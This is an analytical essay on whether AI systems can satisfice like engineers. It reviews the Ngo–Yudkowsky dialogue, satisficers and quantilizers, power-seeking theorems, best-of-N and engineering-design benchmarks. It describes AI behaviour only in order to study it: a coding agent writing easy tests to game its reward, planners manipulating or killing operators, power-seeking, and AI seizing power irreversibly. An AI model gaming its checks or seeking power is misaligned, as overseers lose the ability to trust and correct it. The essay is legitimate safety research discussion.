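The same thing happens in design. Suppose a product has four parts, and one candidate in 1,000 works for each.

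| How the engineer can test the parts | Average trials |
|---|---|
| Only all four together | 1 trillion |
| Two together, the other two separately | 1,002,000 |
| Each separately | 4,000 |

The product is equally rare in all three rows, but the rows differ in how early she gets useful information about a mistake. The middle row shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when parts affect each other, as the Hyatt's rods and beams did. Splitting a problem also requires someone to decide what each part must do. A poor split can waste money even when every part passes, which was the complaint behind value-driven design.

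People had to discover this knowledge, such as which beam shapes work and which alloys crack, often by trying ones that failed. Premise 3 is most plausible for tasks where people have already done that work and where an engineer can test the pieces before assembling them. The disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky is largely about tasks where it is unclear whether either condition holds.

### Yudkowsky and Ngo on very hard plans

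Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 dialogue was the engineering task of designing self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules. He expected that soon after one group learned to build dangerously capable AI, others would too, and that the first group would have to do something drastic to prevent a catastrophe. He used the machines to illustrate how difficult that drastic step would be, and did not propose building them.

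In Yudkowsky's view, a plan for such a task has to steer events through a complicated world to a narrow result. To find one, a system must in some way consider possible actions, predict their results, and select the actions that lead to the goal. He said that "the danger is in how hard the agent has to work" to find the plan. A one-line program that prints an instruction to go and save the world is safe, but it has done no work, and the plan is useless. Finding a plan that people could not have found themselves requires a system that understands a great deal about the world and can steer events accurately. If that system steers toward something slightly different from what its makers wanted, it will be just as good at reaching it.

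He thought this would hold whatever went on inside the system. He asked people to imagine a time machine that produces whatever output will result in the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but its outputs might still kill its operators if killing them would lead to more paperclips.

Ngo tried to restate this position. He said AI systems would perform very difficult tasks by "searching over many options to find one that meets our criteria," and a search general enough to succeed would be hard to confine to safe regions. This describes satisficing, because the search has criteria to meet and nothing to maximize. Yudkowsky objected only to the suggestion that such a search is strictly necessary. He thought someone with enough understanding could build a safer kind of system, but the first working systems would probably search in this general way. So he would not have been reassured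 that a system stops when it meets a specification.

Ngo objected that evolution shaped people in a harsh world where gaining power over others helped them, while developers can train an AI on mathematics or science, where seeking power helps much less. Such an AI might become far better than people at research before it became any good at pursuing goals in the world. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could reason a little but could not stay on task for long. Ngo also thought training might produce a planner that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing molecular machines spent 1 percent of its time working out how to kill its operators, that would be enough to kill them.

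Ngo's broadest criticism was that Yudkowsky relied too much on a single abstraction. He thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake in an earlier debate, by expecting AI to advance mainly through improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that AI had made a lot of progress without self-improvement, and that he might have missed something there. But he also thought that someone who had not grasped the abstraction would probably make the same criticism.

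Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a question an engineer could investigate when Ngo asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts those shapes, and nobody considers it dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference might be crucial. If designing the machines required no new kinds of thinking, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He doubted it, but thought one of the more plausible lucky surprises would be a system that designs such machines from a huge store of shallow patterns, without ever learning about people. In terms of the four-part product, Ngo hoped the task could be split into pieces that narrow tools can handle, while Yudkowsky expected that the pieces would have to be solved together.

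Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, added a reason to expect them to interact. A plan that works in many circumstances must include ways to notice and get around obstacles. People who try to stop the plan are also obstacles, so its makers would need it to overcome every kind of interference except their own.

Later exchanges narrowed the gap only a little. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that small improvements in reliability could greatly improve engineering and other work that needs long chains of reasoning. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it does so 90 percent of the time. This could explain a sudden jump in ability without a new kind of search. In a conversation posted in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether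 GPT-3's shallow patterns favored a rival view of AI progress, and Yudkowsky called them some evidence for it. When critics asked what his theory predicts, Yudkowsky answered, in a comment reprinted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), that they were confusing two kinds of theory. He said Newton's theory of gravity has to make bold predictions, but he did not think probability theory should be judged by that standard.

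That answer is reasonable for a piece of mathematics, but less so for a claim about which AI systems people will build first. Ngo is right that such a claim needs evidence from real systems. GPT-3 is no longer a good guide, since current models can keep working on a task far longer than it could.

Engineering history supports Ngo's argument by showing that people can reach extremely rare designs through many small searches. It supports him less than it seems to, because the people doing those searches, unlike narrow tools, could think about the whole aircraft, the customer and the regulator, and notice when the pieces didn't fit. Yudkowsky made the related point that cats have patterns for catching mice but no spaceships, while people have spaceships partly because they do more explicit searching.

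Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for tasks like building another bridge, where earlier bridges provide most of the information needed and engineers can test the steel before anyone crosses. Self-replicating molecular machines have no such predecessors, and Yudkowsky feared that the first serious mistake with a system able to design them would leave nobody alive to make a corrected design.

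## Satisficing as a decision rule for an AI system

Premise 4 claims that AI problem solvers can work to a specification and stop, as engineers do. The most direct way to make it true is to build a system that chooses its actions by a rule that accepts a good enough result. The obvious versions of such a rule can fail even when the task is painting a car, which is a much easier test of the premise than designing molecular machines would be.

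### Asking for one pink car

Arbital gives the example of a very capable AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. Its developers hope it will paint the car and stop.

Designers might cap the system's utility by setting it to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car then adds nothing. But the system can never be sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, and it prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999. It might paint a spare car in case somebody resprays the first, then guard both, then paint more. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more certain, the system will use all the energy it can reach. An agent that always chooses the safer walkway rod, however small the gain in safety, behaves the same way.

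The developers could instead set a threshold on expected utility, such as 0.95, and let the system carry out any plan that reaches it. Just painting the car and turning all reachable matter into pink cars would both pass, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Simon's designer takes the first acceptable option she thinks of, which for a person with a car to paint will be something ordinary, but an AI system may come up with plans in a very different order.

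Mild optimization would limit the search itself, so that the system doesn't push hard toward any extreme. The table compares the three rules, with made-up probabilities for the first two plans.

| Plan | Probability that a car is pink | Capped utility | Threshold of 0.95 | Mild optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint one car | 0.999 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| Paint a spare and guard both | 0.9999 | Rejects | Allows | Depends on how mild |
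| Turn all reachable matter into pink cars | 0.99999999 | Chooses | Allows | Rejects |

A system with a penalty for side effects would still need to be mild. If it tries as hard as possible to reduce its side effects to zero, it tends to exploit any flaws in how its developers measured them. Arbital therefore recommends combining the two, so that the system keeps its impact fairly low and also treats that as good enough. The last column of the table describes what developers want, but they still need a rule that produces it.

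### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

In 2011 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a threshold on expected utility is unstable in a system that can rewrite itself. His satisficer wants an expected total of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. Armstrong compared the utility U that it can expect from two kinds of agent:

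expected U if a maximizer of U exists ≥ expected U if a satisficer of U exists.

This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target may reach it more easily by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the details to the new agent.

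A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, since they meet her target, so before the toss she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9, or 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and could expect 9. She could also commit to a complete strategy before the toss, but the only one that reaches her target is the maximizer's.

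The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most other cases. As several readers pointed out, a satisficer that already has a passing plan gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, which is just another option that passes. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own decision rule but also approves of others.

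That is still a serious weakness, because the system could bring in a maximizer without rewriting itself, by building a separate one as a helper. The helper might carry on after the satisficer has what it needs. Engineers do something similar when they run an optimization program because that is the quickest way to get a part under its weight limit. The same choice arises on a small scale at many steps in a search, where taking the highest-ranked candidate is as easy as taking a random good one. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their makers have very carefully banned all such shortcuts. His argument shows that a threshold doesn't rule out the danger. How likely a satisficer is to take such a shortcut depends on which plan that meets the threshold it finds first.

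### Power-seeking without maximizing

Another worry about maximizers is that they will tend to stay switched on and keep their options open, because doing so makes most goals easier to reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that this tendency does not depend on maximizing.

One example uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. The agent's utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in one of six possible orders. The table shows, for each decision rule, how many of these orders make survival more likely than death and how many make death more likely. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

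| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice, with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The character survives two-thirds of the time under every rule, averaged over the six orders, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive.

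Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it. The values of any utility function can be reassigned among the outcomes in different ways, and at least n times as many of these ways make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Their proof covers maximizers, satisficers and several other kinds of agent. It depends on the agent being retargetable, which means that changing its goal can change its choice from the smaller set to the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli expect better AI systems to be more retargetable, since people can direct a useful system to many tasks.

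The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. An agent that picks outcomes at random also counts as tending to seek power, so the result does not show that satisficers pursue power with any persistence. The theorem also gives equal weight to every reassignment of utilities, including goals that no developer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. But the theorem does show that an agent would not lose the tendency just because it settles for a good enough outcome.

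Their result for quantilizers assumes the agent starts from a uniform distribution, which treats every option as equally likely. The case for quantilizers, however, depends on starting from a distribution people have reason to trust.

### The quantilizer's bound

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing. The system starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions people might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In this example, it imitates people when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer over the actions people might take as q approaches zero.

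Suppose people take a certain action with probability D. A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it takes that action with a probability of at most D/q. Adding up the harm from all possible actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that keep harm this low.

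The rule also deals with Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer is an effective way to pass a threshold, but if people asked to paint a car almost never build one, a quantilizer will almost never do so either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten apple. A random choice is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

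Suppose that when people paint cars, one job in 10 million ends in a disaster. The table gives the highest chance of disaster that the bound allows.

| q | Harm multiplied by at most | Chance of disaster at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | No limit |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper bound of 100,000 on the probability of disaster, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to fall below 1 in 100,000 with this q, people would have to cause a disaster in fewer than one job in 10¹⁷, and no record of human work is long enough to establish a rate that low.

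Developers would want such a tiny q because some solutions are very rare, and the inequality that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its chance of success. If only one in a trillion of the plans that people might try would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q at 1 in 100 will pick a successful plan at most once in 10 billion attempts. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about 1 in a trillion (about 40 bits of selection), which removes the protection. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well, such as designing another bridge, and offers little for the kind of task that worried Yudkowsky.

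A better trusted distribution could change this. If one in 1,000 of an experienced engineer's ideas would work, a quantilizer that started from those ideas would need a q of only about 1 in 1,000. But someone would have to vouch for the new distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

The bound also weakens when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a quantilizer with q at 1 in 100 makes six decisions. If each action does separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most 100 times what people would cause. But a particular sequence of six actions can be up to a trillion (100⁶) times as likely as it would be if people chose them. Six individually harmless purchases might together make a dangerous machine. The system could quantilize over complete plans instead, which restores the factor of 100, but then its developers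 need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

### Pinball, a hopping robot and the best of a hundred answers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the score that designers wrote down and everything else they care about. If the unwritten part can do unlimited harm but only limited good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either plain imitation or plain optimization gives a better one. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The hidden benefits of what people do may make up for the hidden harms, and a system that keeps only the top-scoring few percent of actions may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

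Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated environments, each with a misleading score. In a pinball game, a player can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. In all three environments, a system trained to maximize the score exploited it and did badly by the true standard, while the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q at 1 in 100 also clearly beat simple imitation of human players at controlling a hopping robot, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only task of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

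Small samples may explain some of this. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1 percent was about four games. The tests support quantilizing over maximizing a bad score, but they do not show that it usually does much better than copying people. The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

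Language models already use best-of-N selection, which is closely related to quantilization. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N, so its chance of selection is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single try. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between a higher score and less drift from the original model.

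The bound is only as good as the original model, which may itself be the product of strong optimization. Scores can also mislead well before N is very large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when the scoring model is accurate only for typical answers, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends both limiting optimization and improving the score, because less optimization does not fix an unreliable score, and even a better score may fail under too much optimization.

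### What happens to attributes the score leaves out

These limits are worth the trouble because optimizing a flawed score can do a lot of damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions the damage is unbounded. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the AI system's score covers only some of those attributes.

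One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score. No attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

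| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the score helps at first, because the site began with too little revenue and engagement. After the score passes 10, every further gain lowers true utility. The loss per point gained is largest in the last 1 percent, which raises the score by 0.14 and lowers true utility by almost 2.

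Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum, because any resources still spent on that attribute could be moved to raise the score slightly. Their second theorem is that if a missing attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score will eventually push true utility below any given level. This requires that gains in one attribute cannot compensate people indefinitely for losses in another. If a unit of revenue could always make up for a lost unit of well-being, trading well-being for revenue at that rate would not lower true utility.

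Both theorems are about a system that optimizes fully, so they do not apply to one that stops early. In the example, a satisficer that stopped at a score of 10 would achieve the best possible result. But it would need to be given that number, and somebody who can see only the score cannot tell that the best result comes at 10. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Their argument is a good reason to stop early, but it also means that nobody can calculate how early to stop.

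### Agents that aim for a range

Another approach is to give the system a target range instead of a score to maximize. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent of this kind in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Its goal is a set of acceptable average results on several measures. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

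With a single measure, the agent works roughly as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest average total that it could still reach after each possible action.
2. It picks an action freely, either at random or by some safety rule.
3. If that action would lead to totals that are too high or too low, it also picks an action that errs in the other direction, and chooses between the two at random so that the average falls within the range.
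4. It carries out the chosen action, works out which range it now has to hit, and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that this always meets the goal if the goal is achievable.

If the acceptable probability of success in the pink-car problem is between 0.95 and 0.999, a plan that turns all matter into pink cars does not qualify on its own, because its probability of success is above the upper limit. Handing the job to a maximizer would exceed the limit for the same reason, which makes Armstrong's shortcut much less appealing. But an agent could still use extreme means to land inside the range, and the guarantee covers only averages. For example, an agent that aims for an average of one pink car could toss a coin and paint either two or none. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose results vary less.

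They would use the freedom in step 2 to add safety. The agent might avoid situations from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder, or stay close to what people normally do. They advise against maximizing even these criteria, and suggest that the agent instead choose at random, favoring actions that do well on them.

The method assumes that the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which the same situation never occurs twice. The published tests used small random worlds and recorded how much computation the method needs. This seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of measures. The tests did not examine whether the agent causes less harm than a maximizer. Early experiments with a single measure suggested that a learning system could use the method without being given the model.

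More recent work has tested satisficing in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns by trial and error. The algorithm in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) stops exploring once it finds an option that beats its aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that such an agent never stops exploring if the level is too high, and studies how to adjust the level from experience, much as Simon's job seeker lowers her standards. These experiments study how agents learn to make good choices, and they can't measure side effects because a bandit problem has none.

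### What mildness costs

Google DeepMind considers satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for making very capable AI safe. It accepts the reasoning behind them, which is that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than finding the behavior developers want. But it expects these designs to perform significantly worse because they restrict all of the system's planning, not just the harmful part, so it does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance.

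DeepMind does not measure this loss in performance, and notes that most such methods are untested in the most advanced systems. The quantilizer's arithmetic suggests that the loss depends heavily on the task. It is small for painting a car, which nearly everyone who tries can do, and enormous for a problem that only one human plan in a trillion would solve. A developer who sells a single system for all tasks would lose the most performance on the hard ones, where customers have the most to gain from a better system.

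The exception DeepMind mentions limits how far ahead the system plans rather than how hard it searches. If a coding agent's reward depends on passing tests that it wrote itself, it can learn to write easy tests. In the experiments DeepMind cites, an overseer rewards tests that look useful when the agent writes them, and training does not reward the agent for their later effect on its code. This method prevented the cheating in language-model agents, though a simple version could leave a system unable to make long-term plans. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead describes an agent that maximizes expected reward some of the time and lets a mentor choose its actions the rest of the time.

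Limits on optimization might also become less necessary as AI improves. A system that learns what people value from evidence, and reasons under uncertainty well enough to do original science, should infer that its estimates are least reliable for strange, untried outcomes. It would then discount those estimates without a rule forcing it to, as a careful engineer discounts the best of a million estimated strengths. This is a reasonable hope for a system that is trying to learn what people want. But a system with a fixed and slightly wrong goal could be just as good at science, and it would discount only for uncertainty about how to reach that goal.

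## Applying specifications, margins and outside checks to AI problem solvers

Premise 4 could also hold without any special decision rule inside the AI. Engineering codes, calculations and tests determine whether a design passes, however hard the engineer searched for it. People could likewise accept an AI system's proposals only if they meet a specification, using checks the system cannot alter. This already works fairly well when AI designs simple structures. It is much harder when the AI system itself is the product to be specified and checked.

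### A designer that cannot influence its checker

In August 2026, engineers at Fuzhou University in China published a system of this kind for beams, trusses and frames. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, describe how it works:

1. A language model turns a written request into a design, with dimensions and materials.
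2. A solver, which divides the structure into small elements, calculates the stresses and how far each part sags.
3. A code checker compares these figures with fixed limits. For example, a beam supported at both ends may sag by at most 1/250 of its span.
4. If the design fails, the model receives a list of violations, with the size of each and advice such as making the beam deeper. It revises the design and tries again, up to ten times.
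5. If the design passes but scores poorly on safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, the model proposes three variations. The solver analyzes each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

The first four steps are satisficing. The fifth adds a little optimization, since picking the best of three designs applies about 1.6 bits of selection.

Luo and colleagues ran 44 cases ten times each, with and without the feedback in steps 4 and 5.

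| Structure | Cases | Passed without feedback | Passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam supported at both ends | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Beam fixed at one end | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Beam over several supports | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The improvement came from the feedback. Without it, a single prompt, one agent with all the tools and a team of five agents all had a pass rate of 56.8 percent. A smaller test detected no difference between two language models inside the loop, but 15 runs with the second model were too few to rule out a difference.

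About six of the 440 runs with feedback failed, all on frames. They failed because of how the frames' members were arranged, and the system can resize members but can't rearrange them. A system that can't fix a failure is still useful if it reports it clearly. This one stopped after ten attempts, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to an engineer.

The model can't use argument to get a bad design past the solver or the checker, but it can still exploit a danger that both leave out. The structures were also simple, flat ones that engineers understand very well. Luo and colleagues call their system an assistant and leave responsibility for the design with a qualified engineer.

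### Harder engineering tests

EngDesign, an early test of whether language models can meet engineering specifications, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics and computer chips. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) graded most answers by simulating the design. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 percent of the tasks, and no model passed any of the analog chip tasks. When o3 could see its results and try again, it passed almost 60 percent of a smaller set of tasks after ten rounds. The two most common errors were gaps in engineering knowledge and violations of stated constraints.

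In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models watch a running simulation and interrupt it when something went wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged 65.4 points out of 100 on 92 of the tasks with this help, and 51.9 without it. These averages include partial credit, so they are not comparable with o3's pass rate of 34 percent.

Newer tests are closer to paid engineering work. For *PLE*, a set of 85 tasks published in October 2026, an agent has to find the relevant requirements among an average of 61 project files and produce drawings, schedules or reports. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, report a top score of 50.6 percent, by Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the design tasks use the formula

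score = 0.4 × share of constraints met + 0.6 × G × quality.

G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (those for safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. Where the goal is low cost, quality is 0 for a plain design that complies and 1 for the cheapest design that could comply. The table shows three made-up designs.

| Design | Constraints met | All hard constraints met? | Quality | Score |
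|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap, but unsafe in one respect | 97% | No | Not counted | 0.39 |
| Safe, at the ordinary cost | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Safe and much cheaper | 100% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.70 |

This formula treats safety as a limit that no saving can offset, as critics of requirements such as Hulse and colleagues suggested. A design that is merely good enough earns less than half the marks. Han and colleagues included the quality term because two wiring plans can both satisfy every code check while one costs over 20 percent more to install.

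On the tasks scored this way, Claude Opus 5.5 met an average of 91 percent of the constraints, but only 41.3 percent of its designs met every hard constraint. Small failure rates add up, as they did for the structure with forty members. A design with ten independent hard constraints, each met 91 percent of the time, would meet all ten only 39 percent of the time.

Agents also do worse when conditions vary. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested how well six agents build simulation models of engineering systems. Their average scores were lowest for working across a range of operating conditions and for recovering from disturbances, at about 28 out of 100 each, and highest for output quality, at 38.

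### The margins that models leave

A few of these experiments also recorded how much spare strength the designs had. In the Fuzhou tests, designs made without feedback had an average minimum safety factor of about 10.4, far more than the task required. With feedback, the average fell to 6.7 and the structures used 5.8 percent less material. Despite the higher average, none of the trusses or frames designed without feedback met the code. The models had made some structures far too strong and others inadequate.

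Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, when they asked four models from late 2025 to design aluminum parts. The models had to achieve a safety factor between 2 and 5 while using as little material as possible. Without feedback from a solver, 6 of 27 designs fell within the range. At least half of each model's designs were too strong, and three of the four models also produced some that were too weak. With feedback, 49 of 83 designs fell within the range.

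Designs that passed had average safety factors of 4.0 to 5.0, depending on the model. An optimizer minimizing material would have reduced the safety factor to about 2. The agents stopped revising soon after a design entered the accepted range, usually from above, so the extra strength came from their starting designs and early stopping. It is hard to tell whether it also reflects any judgment about how much strength was prudent.

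In one of the EngDesign tasks that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent had to design a controller to hold an object in the air with magnets. The specification required a phase margin of more than 45 degrees. Phase margin measures how much extra delay a controller can tolerate before the system becomes unstable. A classical tuning method gave 32 degrees, while the agent reached almost 70. The agent therefore left more margin than the specification required, although this is a single example and it may not have done so deliberately.

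The Fuzhou system also had rules to stop the model from making designs less safe to save material. For example, the model could not shrink a beam whose safety score was low. In a test on nine cases, removing these rules made no detectable difference, and every design still passed. But the test compared only compliance and an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the safety margins shrank.

On this evidence, models start with crude, uneven margins and trim them when a solver shows how much strength is spare. None of the three studies tested whether a model would keep extra strength against a danger its checks don't cover. This question matters because, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out, even safety factors address only failures that engineers anticipated.

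### Choosing what to check

A solver can calculate whether a bench will hold 200 pounds, but someone first has to decide that 200 pounds is the right load. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) had an agent make such decisions for 50 objects, including a park bench, a hammer and an electric toothbrush. The agent used a few words of description to decide how people use each object, where its supports are, what forces act on it and what it is made of. Each object took 6.5 minutes and cost $1.30 on average.

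No test suite can check these decisions, so two panels of language models graded them. Both panels gave high grades to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects and to the materials for 19. The panels' agreement was only 0.19 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, the grades are a weak guide to how good the agent's choices were, and an AI reviewer is a much less dependable outside check than a solver.

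Hidden assumptions can also decide whether a design passes. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) reports 30 trials in which language models were asked for robot designs, and none of the results could be verified as feasible. It worked better to have the language model first write down its physical formulas, constraints and objectives, which people can inspect and correct before an ordinary optimization program searches for a design. The program guarantees that its answer is feasible, but only according to the formulas it was given.

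### When the AI system is the product

In all these examples, a bench, a beam or a robot has to pass, and the argument from engineering is more ambitious if the AI system itself has to. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers whether engineering methods can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI here means AI at least as capable as people in every area. Byrnes worked for several years at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

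According to Byrnes, engineers who build things that must not fail know exactly what the product should do and in what conditions it has to work. They also understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They test it to compare measurements with these predictions, because a surprising measurement may reveal something the theory left out, even if the product passes.

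Byrnes contrasts this with an AI system that makes a fortune by founding and running a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. The system would be valuable because it could find things to do that nobody had specified.

| What the engineer needs | A beam in the Fuzhou tests | An AI that founds companies |
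|---|---|---|
| An exact purpose | Carry a stated load without sagging too far | Unknown in advance |
| A known environment | Stated spans, loads and supports | A changing world that the AI helps to change |
| Deep understanding | A well-tested theory of how beams bend | No theory that predicts its decisions |

Byrnes still thinks that rigorous engineering is the only approach with a chance of working when a system must succeed the first time it faces real conditions. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and nobody could rehearse that on Earth. Very capable AI systems would also at some point have their first real opportunity to take power irreversibly. Byrnes thinks that nobody yet knows how to apply rigorous engineering to AGI. The specification would presumably have to describe the system's motives instead of its individual actions.

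### Achiam's specification

Byrnes was partly replying to Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam called the rejection of safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes ever made by a group of otherwise very smart people. In 2022 he urged researchers to "actually write a damn specification, even if it's like pulling teeth." He meant hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in particular applications and what error rates were acceptable.

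One could reply to Byrnes that a specification need only list what the system must not do, such as break the law, just as a building code restricts an architect without saying what to build. Byrnes answers that a clever system following the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while a system following their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things.

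The first half of this answer is convincing, since optimizers already find loopholes in much simpler problems. The second half goes too far. Even a well-meaning architect needs to know how much load a floor must carry, and a detailed rule can settle a question on which decent people disagree and give testers something definite to check. But Byrnes is right that a longer specification doesn't make a system more likely to obey it.

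A commenter on the post proposed a different way to avoid specifying everything the system should do, using methods developed by Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems. These methods start from the outcomes people want to prevent and work back to the conditions that make them possible. If a machine must not be struck by lightning, its designers should treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a condition to prevent. For an AI system, being connected to the internet during a hacking test could be such a condition. This is a promising way to write constraints for known dangers, but an AI that invents new technologies can also create new dangers.

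### Reliability on narrow tasks

Another commenter thought Byrnes was judging engineering methods against too large a problem. Seat belts and good brakes are worth having even though they don't solve every problem that cars cause. Similarly, engineers could aim for an AI system that resists certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time.

Byrnes replied that this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at low speed and then driving it fast in cold rain. It might be 99.99 percent reliable on the track and fail almost every time on the road. Engineers need to understand why the car works to predict how it will behave outside the test conditions.

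Making AI more capable in small steps and testing at each one does not protect against this if the first test to go wrong is also the last. Byrnes compares the plan to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by setting off a bomb of one-tenth the size, and then one of two-tenths. Gradual testing can still help when a theory predicts how the measurements should change at each step, because a departure from the prediction gives a warning. Airbus had such a theory for the A380 wing and could predict its breaking point to within 3 percent. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system would seize an opportunity to take power.

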